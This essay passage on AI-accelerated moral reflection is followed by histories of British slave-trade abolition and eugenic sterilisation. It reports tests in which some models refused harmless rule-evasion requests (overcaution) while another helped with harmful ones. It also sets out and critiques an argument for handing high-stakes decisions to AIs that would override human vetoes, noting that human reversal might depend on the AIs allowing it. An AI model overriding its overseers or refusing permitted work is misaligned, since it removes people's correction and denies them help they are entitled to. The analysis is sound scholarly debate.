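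AI should also be quick at checking consistency. It could compare thousands of criminal sentences and find, say, that a country's courts punish shoplifting more harshly than tax fraud involving far larger sums. The country could make its sentences consistent by being either gentler with shoplifters or harsher with fraudsters, and would have to decide which. Bentham's Bulldog grants that reasoning may only make beliefs more coherent, in which case someone with the wrong starting points would still be wrong.

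AI could speed up fact-finding only where the evidence already exists. It could analyse decades of court records in a day. But if no country has tried the reform, it would take five years to find out how many of the people spared prison commit another crime within five years. A simulation might give an earlier estimate, but it would have to use data from a society that still relied on prisons.

Hearing the people affected is harder to classify. An AI could interview every prisoner, victim and prison officer at the same time, in their own languages, and report what their answers had in common. This would save years if these people already knew what they wanted to say. But people think of many objections only once they are living under a new arrangement, as the freed people did in Anderson's account of emancipation. Having an AI predict everyone's views from their past writing would be faster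 still, but then nobody could surprise the researchers or refuse to cooperate.

AI could do little to shorten the time people spend living with the decision. A child whose mother receives a community sentence instead of three years in prison still takes eighteen years to grow up. Forethought's researchers fear that institutions that learn by trial and error over human lifetimes will be too slow for an accelerated world. That is a good reason to start small trials early, but not to skip them.

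In the model of expected loss, when half of all errors were irreversible, AI had to supply slightly more than half of the improvement that fifty years would bring. Nobody has measured how much of that improvement comes from finding arguments and checking consistency, and how much comes from trials and complaints. The share probably varies by question. Argument may account for nearly all of the improvement on how to compare populations of different sizes, but probably not on prison reform.

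### Learning a conclusion and coming to care about it

Changing one's character might be the slowest part of reflection. In *How long is the long reflection?*, a November 2026 essay for Forethought's *ForeWord*, Stefan Torges argues that people who expect reflection to take months are treating two different processes as one.

Torges distinguishes learning, which means coming to more accurate beliefs about matters of fact, from becoming, which means changing what one values and how one makes decisions. He expects AI to speed up learning greatly. People could act on an AI's findings at once by deferring to it, as they defer to experts now, although understanding the findings for themselves would take longer. He thinks AI can do much less to speed up becoming.

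Torges imagines an AI that simulates a person's future reflection and reports the outcome. It might tell her that after enough reflection she would want, above all else, to maximise a particular crystalline structure, or that she would lose her desire for revenge if she became a more whole person. Hearing this would not make her care about crystals or stop wanting revenge. He thinks her values would change only if she went through the experiences that would change them. Different ways of simulating her reflection might also produce different results, and she would have to choose which to trust.

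Torges argues that it wouldn't help for the AI simply to predict her choice. Let f(x) be what she would choose after hearing the prediction x. A prediction that stays accurate once she has heard it must satisfy f(x) = x. If she defies every prediction, no such x exists and the AI can't give her an accurate one. If several exist, the AI determines her choice by deciding which one to announce. If there is exactly one, either she would have made that choice anyway or the announcement caused it. Torges concludes that she hasn't reflected any faster in any of these cases.

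That seems too pessimistic, because an AI could also give her the reasons that would have moved her. If she would give up her desire for revenge in ten years because she had learned why the other person acted as he did, the AI could tell her why today, and she could judge the explanation for herself. Some of what looks like becoming may be learning that is slow because the relevant information takes years to arrive.

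Torges accepts that AI could help people discover moral facts, if such facts exist. But he says people would still have to be willing to act on those facts, which might at first seem alien or abhorrent. He makes an exception for the view that anyone who grasps a moral fact is overwhelmingly motivated to follow it, since learning the facts would then be enough.

His essay gives less support for the claim that becoming happens on the timescale of a human life. Some people's priorities change within weeks of having a child. Torges thinks AI could act as a mentor, coach or friend, and a good mentor can presumably help someone change sooner. But the faster an adviser changes a person's values, the harder it is for that person to tell whether they were taught or manipulated. Torges says people would have to judge this by the methods the AI used and the quality of the relationship.

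His distinction also matters less for harms that are already happening. A government can ban a cruel practice because the argument against it is good, even if most citizens are unmoved by it, and the victims benefit as soon as the practice stops. Becoming matters more for whether the ban survives the next election, and for permanent choices about what the future should contain.

Torges thinks the length of the reflection is partly a choice. It could last thousands of years if people want to go through the whole process themselves, or months if they hand almost all of it to AI. Handing it over would in effect give control to the people they would have become after thousands of years of reflection, and he expects those people to seem extremely alien. The present generation would have to live in the world those people wanted while still holding its own values.

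### Handing decisions over instead of helping people decide

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) also doubts that people would come to care about what reflection recommends, and he treats this as a reason to put AI in charge. He wants most high-stakes decisions to be made by AIs that think carefully about moral philosophy and change their own values in response to good arguments.

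He gives three reasons. Developers can design AIs to be virtuous, whereas evolution produced humans without selecting for virtue. AIs may become far more intelligent than people, which would help with hard factual questions. And in a period of very fast technological change, AIs could make decisions in time.

Handing decisions over to an AI is a different proposal from accelerated reflection, in which humans do the reflecting and AI helps them finish sooner. After a handover, the AI can act without first convincing people, as it would have to if it were only helping them reflect. The two arrangements lead to different decisions only when people disagree with the AI.

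Bentham's Bulldog thinks the AI should usually prevail in those cases. He compares a human veto to letting an amateur overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. He guesses that past societies with AI advisers would have corrected some of their worst errors and kept others. People would be most willing to correct the errors that required the least sacrifice, so the remaining errors would be the ones they most resisted correcting. One of his examples is wild animal suffering. He expects that most people would not care much even if a superintelligent AI told them it mattered a great deal.

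Resistance to moral advice is a problem for anyone who hopes that better arguments will be enough, since plenty of people already conclude that eating meat is wrong and go on eating it. But the chess comparison depends on an agreed test of who is better, which ethics lacks. We know that Carlsen is better than an amateur because he wins, and both players agree on what winning is. Without such a test, resistance to an AI's moral advice could be either prejudice or the last thing preventing a bad mistake.

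He also replies to the objection that a handover would disenfranchise humans. He expects almost all future beings with interests to be digital minds, and a human majority might deny them any say. A handover could simply mean giving them political rights and letting them outvote humans. As a compromise, humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided how to use the rest of the universe. The argument depends heavily on digital minds being conscious, or at least on a serious chance that they are. The compromise would leave AIs in charge of nearly everything that, in his view, matters most.

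He estimates that the stakes are very large. He guesses that a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of a future that AIs organise according to moral facts, if such facts exist. He also guesses that a future nobody guided by moral thinking would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise, and so under 1% of the value of the best future. These guesses depend on the view that most of the universe's potential value is easy to miss.

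Before any handover, he would want strong evidence that the AIs were not secretly pursuing other aims. He would also want them to be better philosophers than the best humans, to change their preferences only for good reasons, and to be unwilling to lock in their present values. They should first prove themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company, and people should spend a period making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

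If the handover came early, he would want a legal process by which humans could take power back, something like a constitutional convention. This safeguard is important but might not last. He thinks AIs will eventually be so far ahead of us that competition will favour leaving critical decisions to them. A human vote to reclaim power might then work only if the AIs chose to respect it. On the Forethought podcast, he and the researcher Fin Moorhouse discussed whether a handover should be reversible at all, or whether people should bind themselves to it.

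The model of expected loss shows how much this matters. Suppose a handover took one year but made nine errors in ten irreversible. With the same invented values as before, the expected loss is

1 + p(0.9 × 1000 + 0.1 × 20) = 1 + 902p.

The slow path had an expected loss of 101 when half its errors were irreversible. The handover does better only if the AI's chance of error is below about 11%, roughly the model's figure for fifty years of human reflection. If only one in twenty errors on the slow path were irreversible, the AI's chance of error would have to be below about 6%.

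Bentham's Bulldog would reject these figures, since he expects humans left to themselves to do very badly. He cites Williams's argument that nearly every society has had terrible moral blind spots. But AI systems learn from human writing, so they may share the blind spots of the societies that produced it.

### How anyone would recognise good AI philosophy

The case for a handover therefore depends on how good AI's moral thinking would be. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they couldn't, he thinks AIs would probably get closer to the right answers than humans do. In his view, current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students.

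His optimism comes partly from an analogy with humans. Evolution gave people general reasoning abilities that let them answer some philosophical questions, even though it didn't select them for getting such questions right. Superintelligent AI might acquire philosophical skill in the same way. He isn't sure it would. A sceptic can reply that philosophers still disagree about most of these questions, so it is hard to say how much skill evolution supplied.

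He also considers two deliberate methods. In the first, human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, and developers use the grades to produce AIs somewhat better than most human philosophers. Those AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. The method relies on people being able to recognise philosophy that is better than their own. This is plausible when the gap in ability is small, since many students can tell that a great philosopher is doing excellent work they couldn't have done themselves. It is less clear that they could rank two philosophers who were both far better than them. Moorhouse doubts that repeated self-evaluation works as well as the plan requires.

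Good reasoning may also lead to more than one conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal follower of Kant, who puts duties first, might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian, who aims at the greatest total welfare. The graders could then keep raising the standard of argument without bringing the two closer to agreement. If they penalised conclusions that struck them as wrong, they might get agreement, but only by filtering out surprising truths. Bentham's Bulldog and Moorhouse discussed the danger that selecting against "weird" moral conclusions could lock in something mediocre.

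The researcher Carl Shulman proposed the other method. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simplicity. They would then see which AIs did best on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, science and forecasting, and ask those AIs about ethics.

This has the great advantage of an outside test, which philosophers don't have when they grade one another. But the test covers only the part of moral thinking that resembles forecasting. Two AIs could predict elections equally well and still disagree about whether it is wrong to break a promise for a good cause. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the right moral view may require the right starting intuitions, which success in other areas doesn't guarantee. He suggests trusting answers that very different AIs agree on. Agreement is good evidence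 when the AIs reach it independently, but AIs trained on much the same human writing would not be very independent.

Lack of feedback may also limit how much extra thinking time helps. Owen Cotton-Barratt observes in Forethought's newsletter that theoretical research on AI alignment is harder to automate than experimental research, because there is no verifiable signal of progress. In the same newsletter, James Tillman says that using more computing power on a task probably keeps improving AI performance for longer in areas such as mathematics, where a model can recognise small steps forward. If so, AI might prove many theorems with the 10,000 units of effort but make little progress in moral philosophy.

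### Tests of models' moral reasoning

The philosopher Seth Lazar and his colleagues have run several tests of how well current AI models reason about ethics. He concludes that the models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar describes an early test from April 2025, in which people and models wrote analyses of twelve short cases. Human judges, who did not know which analyses were by models, rated the models' work at least as highly as the people's. When the researchers added irrelevant detail, the models tended to do less well relative to the people.

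In a larger test, models had to pick out the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. This time irrelevant details and surrounding chat made little difference. Lazar says this skill now looks nearly solved for short written cases, but he considers whether the test is too easy to tell capable models apart.

MoReBench, a benchmark from another group, gave lower results. Philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria for moral dilemmas, and the best models scored about 60 to 70% on the weighted criteria. Nobody had measured how well humans do on the same task, so it is hard to tell whether those scores are poor. When Lazar and a colleague had models write the criteria, scores rose as high as 89%.

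Lazar thinks scores rose with the models' criteria because those criteria were less ambiguous. In support of this, scores also rose significantly when he and his colleague removed ambiguities from the philosophers' criteria. Models might also find it easier to satisfy criteria written in their own style. That could explain some of the rise, but the result with the philosophers' criteria makes it less likely to explain all of it.

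Two other results are less encouraging for moral reflection. Lazar's group asked models to help users get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without proper authority, in cases where helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved obedience. A model that defends every existing rule would be little help to a society trying to find out which of its rules are wrong. xAI's Grok helped even with many requests that were plainly harmful. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini distinguished the cases better.

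The group also tested whether models' value judgements are coherent. They took statements that could be improved in seven steps, for instance by increasing the number of people who benefit, and had models choose between each version and an unrelated alternative. A coherent model should choose the statement more often as it improves. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

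Models seemed most coherent on subjects close to their alignment training. Lazar suspects that on other subjects they fall back on the jumble of viewpoints in their original training data, though he has not yet tested this. If he is right, models would be least reliable on unfamiliar moral questions, which are the ones deep reflection would most need to settle.

These tests measure whether a model's answers are reasonable, meaning well argued and within a socially acceptable range. Lazar chose this standard because people in a liberal democracy reasonably disagree about deep moral questions. The standard suits an assistant that helps people think. But in 1800 an answer defending slavery would have fallen within the acceptable range in many places, so a high score is not evidence that a model could find a moral catastrophe its own society had missed.

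A good written analysis doesn't show that a model will act well, either. Lazar separates understanding reasons from being disposed to act on them, and most of his group's work so far concerns understanding. Short written cases also make the task easier because, he argues, whoever reduced a real situation to a few hundred words has already picked out most of what matters.

### Keeping competition away from deliberation

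AI might also give people time. Aldred's reading list includes a 2021 proposal by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to separate deliberation from competition. In his terms, deliberation is how people work out what they want and who they want to become. Competition pushes them to become whoever can win, and to adopt whichever ideas spread most easily.

Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals and each wants time to think. They could agree to stop competing, but the agreement would have to cover economic growth as well as war, since either might give one of them an advantage later. Christiano suggests instead that each have an AI that earns money, provides protection and gains influence on their behalf. Alice and Bob would think at a human pace and, once they knew what they wanted, tell their AIs how to use what the AIs have accumulated.

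Christiano imagined this lasting ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, although he later said that this much time might not be realistic. He thought each year of waiting would lose only about a billionth of the future's value. Like Bostrom's estimates, that figure measures value in the far future and largely leaves out those who suffer in the meantime, though Alice and Bob could still end an obvious wrong at once.

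The plan works only if their AIs faithfully serve them and can protect them from outside events. Persuasion is the hardest thing to guard against, because Alice needs to talk to other people to think well, and those people can use the same conversations to manipulate her. Christiano did not expect to be able to separate useful conversation from manipulation completely.

Wei Dai, who thinks that more time won't be enough to cure people's weakness at philosophy, worries that AI will become better at persuading people than at philosophy. One reason to share this worry is that persuasion is easier to measure. A developer can ask people whether they have changed their minds, as experiments on AI persuasion already do, and train a model to change more minds. No comparable measurement shows whether the new opinions are better than the old ones. Such an AI could spread a moral fad to millions of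 people in weeks, giving each of them an argument that seemed convincing.

Dai and Christiano made very different guesses about the damage from bad deliberation. Dai thought it would destroy well over half of the future's potential value, for instance because people accept bad ideas and have their AIs lock them in. Christiano put the loss at about 10% from failures that the wisest living people could avoid and another 10% from harder ones. They differed partly over how often people recover from bad ideas. Dai pointed to intelligent friends he had been unable to talk out of conspiracy theories. Christiano saw little evidence in history of permanent decline, and worried more about people making a bad view permanent before they had time to recover. He favoured temporary limits on the binding commitments that AI would make possible.

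Dai also questioned whether people would think well if they no longer had to compete. He suggested that good habits of reasoning spread partly because societies that lacked them lost wars or fell behind in wealth. This is close to Larks's objection to a long reflection without economic growth. Christiano agreed that competition provides a check and that losing it is frightening. He suggested, among other things, keeping safer kinds of rivalry, such as countries competing to be good places to live.

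Slow deliberation also has a drawback in bargaining. At the start, neither Alice nor Bob knows who will end up with more power, so both have reason to promise to treat the loser well. If they talk for twenty years while their AIs compete at full speed, one of them may have won before they reach an agreement, and the winner would then have little to gain from the promise. They could settle early, but a hurried agreement might commit them to a way of deliberating that neither would have chosen with more time.

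## Abolishing the British slave trade: what gradual reform cost

Britain abolished its slave trade twenty years after an organised campaign against it began, and fifteen years after the House of Commons agreed that the trade should end. Traders bought people in Africa and shipped them across the Atlantic for sale. Slavery itself continued on the plantations of the British Caribbean until the 1830s.

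Campaigners in London formed a committee against the slave trade in 1787, and William Wilberforce, a member of Parliament, led their cause in the Commons. After official inquiries between 1788 and 1790, he proposed abolition in April 1791 and lost by 163 votes to 88. He tried again on 2 April 1792, supported by more than 500 petitions. Henry Dundas, the home secretary, proposed adding the word "gradually" to the motion. The Commons accepted his amendment by 193 to 125, then resolved by 230 to 85 that the trade ought gradually to be abolished.

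Three weeks later Dundas proposed that British ships stop supplying foreign colonies in 1793 and that the whole British trade end on 1 January 1800. Other MPs brought the final date forward to 1796, and Dundas withdrew from the proceedings. The unelected House of Lords, which could block any bill, then began its own inquiry, heard witnesses on six days, and put the matter off to the next session.

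The later votes in this table come from Mullen's *Henry Dundas* (2021) and McCarthy's *Bad History* (2022). The two historians disagree sharply about Dundas but agree on the sequence of events.

| Date | What happened | Votes for and against the reform |
|---|---|---|
| 1794 | Commons passes a ban on supplying foreign colonies; Lords postpone it | 56–38 |
| 1795 | Commons puts off Wilberforce's motion | 61–78 |
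| March 1796 | Commons rejects abolition at the last stage | 70–74 |
| 1804 | Commons passes abolition; Lords put it off | – |
| 1805 | Commons rejects abolition | 70–77 |
| 1806 | Parliament bans the supply of foreign colonies | – |
| 1807 | Parliament abolishes the trade from 1 May | Lords 100–36, Commons 283–16 |
| 1833 | Parliament passes the Slavery Abolition Act, in force from August 1834 | – |
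| August 1838 | Apprenticeship, the compulsory labour that replaced slavery, ends early | – |

### Counting the people transported

Mullen takes his figures from SlaveVoyages, a database of surviving records of individual slaving voyages. From 1793 until abolition, British ships made over 2,000 more voyages and carried more than 583,000 people, or nearly 39,000 a year. These figures leave out the last nine months of 1792, which at the same rate would add about 29,000 people.

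The trade was not dying out in the meantime, and there was no good reason to expect that it would. SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade* estimates show 283,959 people boarding British ships between 1801 and 1825, nearly all of whom must have boarded by 1807. That is about 40,600 a year from 1801 to 1807, compared with 37,400 a year from 1793 to 1800. Mullen adds that sugar boomed in the 1790s and that almost all historians now date the decline of the West Indian economy to the following century.

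Eltis estimates in *The Volume and Structure of the Transatlantic Slave Trade* that British ships took 924,500 people from Africa between 1780 and 1807 and landed 862,600. If everyone missing died at sea, the death rate was 6.7%, which would mean about 39,000 deaths among the 583,000. SlaveVoyages (2008) puts the rate for the whole Atlantic trade higher, at about 12%, which would give 70,000 deaths. The lower figure is probably closer, because it comes from British ships in roughly the right years, and Eltis's numbers imply that losses on British ships had fallen from nearly 17% in 1714–1779. But it is rough, because traders often recorded departures in round numbers, and more than 200 voyages in the database apparently landed more people than they had taken on board.

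The total number of people transported is more certain than the number who died, though it is still an estimate. SlaveVoyages probably covers over 95% of voyages from British ports, but the number of captives is often missing. Manning, Zhang and Yi report in *Volume and Direction of the Atlantic Slave Trade, 1650-1870* that, for the trade of all nations, original figures survive for only about a quarter of departures and half of arrivals. Researchers infer the rest from other voyages. Eltis earlier put the British total for 1801–1825 at 257,000, about a tenth below the present estimate. If Mullen's figure were a tenth too high, the true total would be 58,000 people lower, but still more than half a million.

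These figures understate the harm in some respects, because they all exclude people who died during capture or on the way to the coast, people who died soon after landing, and children born into slavery.

In another respect they may overstate the harm done by delay. Opponents of abolition said that foreign ships would take over the trade. Data from SlaveVoyages partly support this. Portuguese and Brazilian ships carried about 673,000 people in 1776–1800 and 1.16 million in 1801–1825, and the trade of all nations fell only from 2.01 million to 1.88 million. Some of the growth in the Portuguese and Brazilian trade would have happened anyway, since Brazil wanted more labour. But in 1791 almost half the people in the British trade had gone on to foreign colonies, and other carriers could have supplied many of those buyers. The rest went to British colonies, where nobody could legally have landed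 them after abolition. So an earlier ban would have prevented fewer than 583,000 people from being shipped into slavery, though nobody knows how many fewer.

The harm done by gradual reform also depends on what Parliament could have done instead. If immediate abolition was impossible in 1792, counting the whole period from then until abolition overstates that harm. But abolition in 1800, the date Dundas himself proposed, would still have stopped the British ships that carried the last 284,000 people.

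### What filled the extra fifteen years

From 1787 to 1792, the campaigners collected evidence and made the moral case against the trade. By 1792 few MPs would say that it was right. As early as 1791 one opponent of abolition, Thomas Grosvenor, granted that it was not an "amiable" trade, but he said that a butcher's trade wasn't either, and a mutton chop was a very good thing. In 1795 Dundas told the Commons that nobody could doubt the propriety of abolition, but that it had to be gradual.

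The practical objections in 1791 were that abolition would ruin the planters, help foreign rivals, deprive the navy of seamen and set off revolts in the colonies. Speakers also claimed that Africans were better off in the West Indies. McCarthy quotes MPs and peers making much the same points until 1797. After 1792, however, security carried more weight. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, a rich French colony that later became Haiti, had revolted in August 1791, and France declared war on Britain in February 1793. Many politicians now saw abolition as a revolutionary cause. McCarthy cites the historian David Richardson, who found that two-thirds of the arguments against abolition in Parliament concerned the economy and national security.

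The moral question was not fully settled. Voting for "gradually" committed an MP to very little, so the 230 to 85 vote may exaggerate how many had been persuaded. In 1794 Robert Peel was still arguing that Africans were not civilised enough for freedom. The Lords had never accepted the principle, and George III was against it. Still, it is hard to find an important moral objection in the later debates that MPs had not heard by 1792.

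The other causes of delay overlapped, so it is impossible to say how much of the fifteen years each accounts for. The Lords stopped the reform in 1792, 1794 and 1804, but the Commons also rejected or postponed it in 1795, 1796 and 1805. About 60 MPs had West Indian connections, against roughly 30 committed abolitionists. The planters and merchants spent over £2,000 defending the trade in 1792–3, twice what the abolitionists spent attacking it. War gave the government its own interest in the trade, because between 1795 and 1808 it bought around 13,400 enslaved men to serve in its West Indian regiments. Carelessness also caused some of the delay. When abolition failed by four votes in March 1796, ten or twelve of its usual supporters were in the country or at the opera.

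Abolitionists finally won with a different case, which Richardson describes as based more on policy than morality, since supporters argued overwhelmingly from the national interest. In 1806 abolitionists concentrated on banning the supply of slaves to foreign colonies, and Wilberforce let others lead. Ministers backed the measures, and the 1807 bill started in the Lords to get round the king's influence. By then France had lost Saint-Domingue and Nelson had won at Trafalgar, so the West Indies seemed safer.

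After 1792, the abolitionists gained a better political opportunity, but their moral argument hardly improved. This fits Rehren and Blunden's doubts about how much moral change comes from people reasoning their way to better beliefs. If AI had been able to produce every argument about the slave trade in 1787, it might have shortened the first five years of the campaign, but it is less clear what it could have done about resistance in the House of Lords.

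The delay did test whether planters would cooperate. In 1797 Charles Ellis, a planter who sat in the Commons, persuaded Parliament to ask the colonial legislatures to improve the conditions of enslaved people. The enslaved population was then supposed to grow by itself, so that planters would no longer need the trade. When the government asked for progress reports in 1804, only Barbados had attempted any reform, and its attempt was token. The Jamaican assembly had meanwhile insisted on its right to obtain labour from Africa.

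That was a fair trial of one kind of gradualism, and the result was bad. But the trial took seven years, during which British ships carried about 270,000 enslaved people. In 1796, the abolitionist MP Charles James Fox had seen no reason to hope for the planters' consent, and their own statements were enough to show he was right.

### Did Dundas obstruct abolition or make it passable?

In 2021 Edinburgh's city council approved new wording for the plaque on Dundas's monument, blaming his actions for the enslavement of more than half a million Africans. Historians have argued about it ever since. Fyfe (2025), in *Politics, Patronage and Personal Ties*, notes the disagreement over whether Dundas supported abolition or delayed it.

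Mullen thinks Dundas delayed abolition. Five days after the 1792 resolution, a London merchant wrote to Simon Taylor, a very rich Jamaican planter, that he was glad negotiations with Dundas had begun. In 1794 Dundas told Wilberforce that he had used all his influence to keep the question from coming up during the war. In March 1796 he spoke at length against the abolition bill, and the planters' society thanked him afterwards. Twelve Scottish MPs voted against the bill that day and one voted for it. Mullen estimates that Dundas brought in at least ten of the votes against, and five fewer would have been enough for the bill to pass the Commons.

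Mullen accepts that Dundas may have been sincere in April 1792. He thinks Dundas's sincerity makes no difference, because Dundas always made abolition depend on the cooperation of colonial legislatures, which planters controlled.

McCarthy replies that Dundas could not have delayed abolition, because it was not going to happen at the time anyway. She attributes this to the king, the Lords, the war, the planters' lobby and Wilberforce's poor management. She also notes that 31 Scottish MPs did not vote in 1796, which is odd if Dundas was marshalling them, and that MPs were free to vote as they liked on abolition, whatever their party. She cites the historian Dale Porter, who thought that Dundas's cut-off date of 1800 did not depend on the planters, and that a law based on Dundas's plan could have worked as well as the 1807 Act. *Henry Dundas and Abolition of the British Slave Trade* (McCarthy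 2023) presents new archival evidence that he was genuinely looking for a gradual route, starting with an immediate end to the trade with foreign colonies.

For 1792, the defence seems right. Even if all 125 MPs who voted against the word "gradually" wanted immediate abolition, they were only 39% of those voting. Some of the others might have supported it if they had been given no milder choice, but Wilberforce thought no bill could get through the Lords. Stephen Fuller, who represented Jamaica's interests in London and had no reason to flatter Dundas, complained that his side would have won in the Commons without "the fatal word gradual". Mullen also accepts that the amendment was an important precondition for abolition, but says it gave abolition's opponents room for years of delay.

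Dundas's later record is harder to defend. In 1800, the year he had proposed for ending the trade, Wilberforce tried to get him to support abolition and expected him to refuse. Dundas was angry with the Jamaican planters by then, but no measure followed. If he believed in 1792 that 1800 was the right date and would not act when it came, he had either changed his mind or found new reasons to wait. Britain was at war, which was a reason to wait, but a gradualist can nearly always find a reason of that sort.

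This does not make Dundas responsible for everyone transported. Even if the 1796 bill had passed the Commons, it would still have faced the Lords, who had blocked a weaker bill two years earlier. McCarthy (2023) complains that the campaigner behind the plaque treated two questions as one: whether Dundas was an abolitionist and whether he delayed abolition. These are separate questions, and how much difference he made is a third. The evidence suggests that he obstructed abolition after 1792 and that it would probably have come late even without him.

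### Elizabeth Heyrick's argument for immediacy

Abolitionists went back to gradualism when they moved on from the slave trade to slavery itself. In 1823 they founded a society for the mitigation and gradual abolition of slavery. The government responded with resolutions to improve the conditions of enslaved people, but again left it largely to the colonial legislatures to carry them out.

Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker from Leicester, attacked gradualism in her pamphlet *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition* (1824). She argued that slave owners were safe as long as they could persuade their opponents to ask for gradual abolition, because a demand for freedom at some later time gave owners nothing definite to refuse, and the public lost interest while everyone discussed the stages. She also thought that if a person has a right to be free, those who hold him have no claim to more time before releasing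 him. She said compensation was due first to the enslaved. Ordinary people, she argued, could begin at once by refusing to buy slave-grown sugar, without waiting for Parliament.

Some of the gradualists' reasons were genuine. Some thought enslaved people needed preparation for freedom because slavery had kept them from education and paid work. Many feared a collapse of the colonial economy, or violence on the scale of Saint-Domingue. Others would have preferred immediate freedom but did not believe Parliament would vote for it, and the defeat of 1791 gave them good reason for doubt.

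The large revolts in the British Caribbean between 1807 and emancipation, in Barbados in 1816, Demerara in 1823 and Jamaica in 1831–32, were by people who were still enslaved. This counts against the fear that sudden emancipation would lead to violence, and it is what one would expect if the danger came from slavery, as Heyrick said. A gradualist could answer that these revolts came before emancipation and so can't show what sudden emancipation would have led to.

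The record of 1792 to 1807 also supports her political argument, but it doesn't show that every gradual reform is a mistake. Under a Pennsylvania law of 1780, children later born to enslaved mothers became free at 28. This was painfully slow and left the mothers enslaved, but the date was binding and did not depend on the owners' consent. The British resolution of 1792 had neither advantage. In 1830 the national anti-slavery society dropped gradual abolition from its name, after women's associations pressed it to change its policy.

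### Freedom in stages, and payment to the owners

The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 was a compromise. It ended slavery in most British colonies on 1 August 1834, when about 800,000 people were enslaved there. Children under six became free at once, but everyone else became an "apprentice" who had to work for their former owner, without pay for most of the week. Apprenticeship was to last until 1840 for field workers and until 1838 for others. After reports of harsh punishment and another campaign in Britain, the colonial legislatures ended it for everyone on 1 August 1838.

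Apprenticeship tested the claim that freed people needed a period of preparation, and Antigua provided a comparison because it skipped apprenticeship and freed everyone in 1834. The disorder that gradualists had predicted did not follow there. Antigua is only one island, and its planters owned so much of the land that freed people had little choice but to keep working for them, so the same policy might have gone differently in Jamaica. But this four-year test produced much better evidence than the years of debate had.

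Parliament paid the owners £20 million, about 40% of a year's government spending, and paid the enslaved nothing. McCarthy mentions that Scots were over-represented among the owners who received money. In 1792 Dundas had proposed covering merchants' losses, but William Pitt, the prime minister, had struck compensation out of the plan. One can defend the payment as necessary to get the Act through, since a few more years of slavery for 800,000 people would have been worse than spending £20 million. That defence explains why the owners received something, but not why the people they had enslaved received nothing and were made to work for them for up to four more years.

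The Act also excluded the East India Company's territories. The Atlantic trade continued after Britain ended slavery in its colonies, with ships of other nations carrying nearly 1.8 million more people between 1826 and 1850.

### What waiting could not undo

Neither the 1807 Act nor the 1833 Act has ever come close to reversal. Parliament could have reopened the trade at any time by an ordinary vote, but instead it made slave trading a serious crime in 1811. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, in the middle of a revolution, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. Napoleon's army and his wish to recover the sugar revenue may explain the reversal better than the speed of the reform does, since abolition survived in Saint-Domingue, where the freed people were strong enough to defeat him. The long debate may have helped Britain's decision last, and victory in the war and the money paid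 to the slave owners probably helped too.

A gradualist can still argue that the effects of the 1807 ban don't prove what a ban in 1792 would have done. By the time the trade ended, planters had had fifteen years to buy more people, which is what Dundas had said they needed. Perhaps an earlier ban would have ruined some of them or weakened the islands during the war. But the government could have compensated ruined planters, as it later did on a far larger scale, and Parliament could have repealed a ban that endangered the colonies. No comparable remedy existed for the people British ships carried away while Parliament waited.

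## Eugenic sterilisation: a fashionable reform that became law

The British Parliament took years to act on abolitionists' good argument, but dozens of legislatures passed eugenic sterilisation laws based on a bad one. Under those laws, American doctors sterilised between 60,000 and 70,000 people, many of them poor patients in state institutions who had no real chance to refuse.

Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population by influencing who has children. Francis Galton, the English scientist who coined the word in 1883, wanted humans to direct their own evolution through selective breeding. *Can Psychiatry be Misused Again?* recounts how later supporters tried to stop people they considered unfit from reproducing, through sterilisation and limits on marriage and immigration.

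### Why it looked like an enlightened reform

Supporters said that mental deficiency, epilepsy, crime and poverty were largely hereditary, and that people with these problems had more children than everyone else. They argued that sterilising these people should greatly reduce the problems within a few generations. *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (Lombardo, 1985) describes a report to Virginia's legislature that proposed to eradicate "feeblemindedness" within two generations. The term was loose and covered mild intellectual disability.

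Sterilisation also looked kinder than the usual alternative of keeping people in institutions for as long as they could have children. A sterilised patient could go home and earn a living, and the state could stop paying to support her.

Before the First World War, eugenics had wide support in American universities. Its main research centre, the Eugenics Record Office in New York, belonged to the Carnegie Institution, endowed by the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie. Support also crossed party lines. International Churchill Society (2009) recounts that Winston Churchill, then a Liberal home secretary, read a booklet on sterilisation by an Indiana prison doctor in 1910. Murphy, one of Canada's best-known campaigners for women's rights, praised Alberta's law in *Sterilization of the Insane* for sterilising 150 patients in three years and called this only a beginning. The Evening Post (1931) reported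 that the socialist writer H. G. Wells and the Bishop of Birmingham were backing a British sterilisation bill. A month earlier, the mostly working-class Women's Co-operative Guild had almost unanimously demanded compulsory sterilisation, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Nation's Welfare* (1931).

The socialist, the bishop and the Liberal minister who agreed were probably all relying on the same small group of specialists, so their agreement was not the independent confirmation it appeared to be. The specialists were also less united than they seemed. *The Sterilisation of the Unfit* (1913), a medical article, conceded that doctors might not be unanimous about heredity, but in the next few lines treated the majority's opinion as settled.

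It is easy to call all this a mistake in hindsight, so it is better to use objections that people could have made at the time. One of them needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose, as many eugenicists did, that feeblemindedness came from a single recessive gene, so that a child has the condition only after inheriting the gene from both parents. Let q be the gene's frequency, so that a fraction q² of people have the condition. If none of them has children, and everyone else mates at random, the frequency after n generations is

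q / (1 + nq).

If one person in a hundred has the condition, q is 0.1. Sterilising every such person for two generations would reduce q to 0.083 and the share of people with the condition from 1% to 0.69%. Reducing that share to 0.1% would take about 22 generations, or over 500 years, because most copies of the gene are in healthy carriers, who would not be sterilised.

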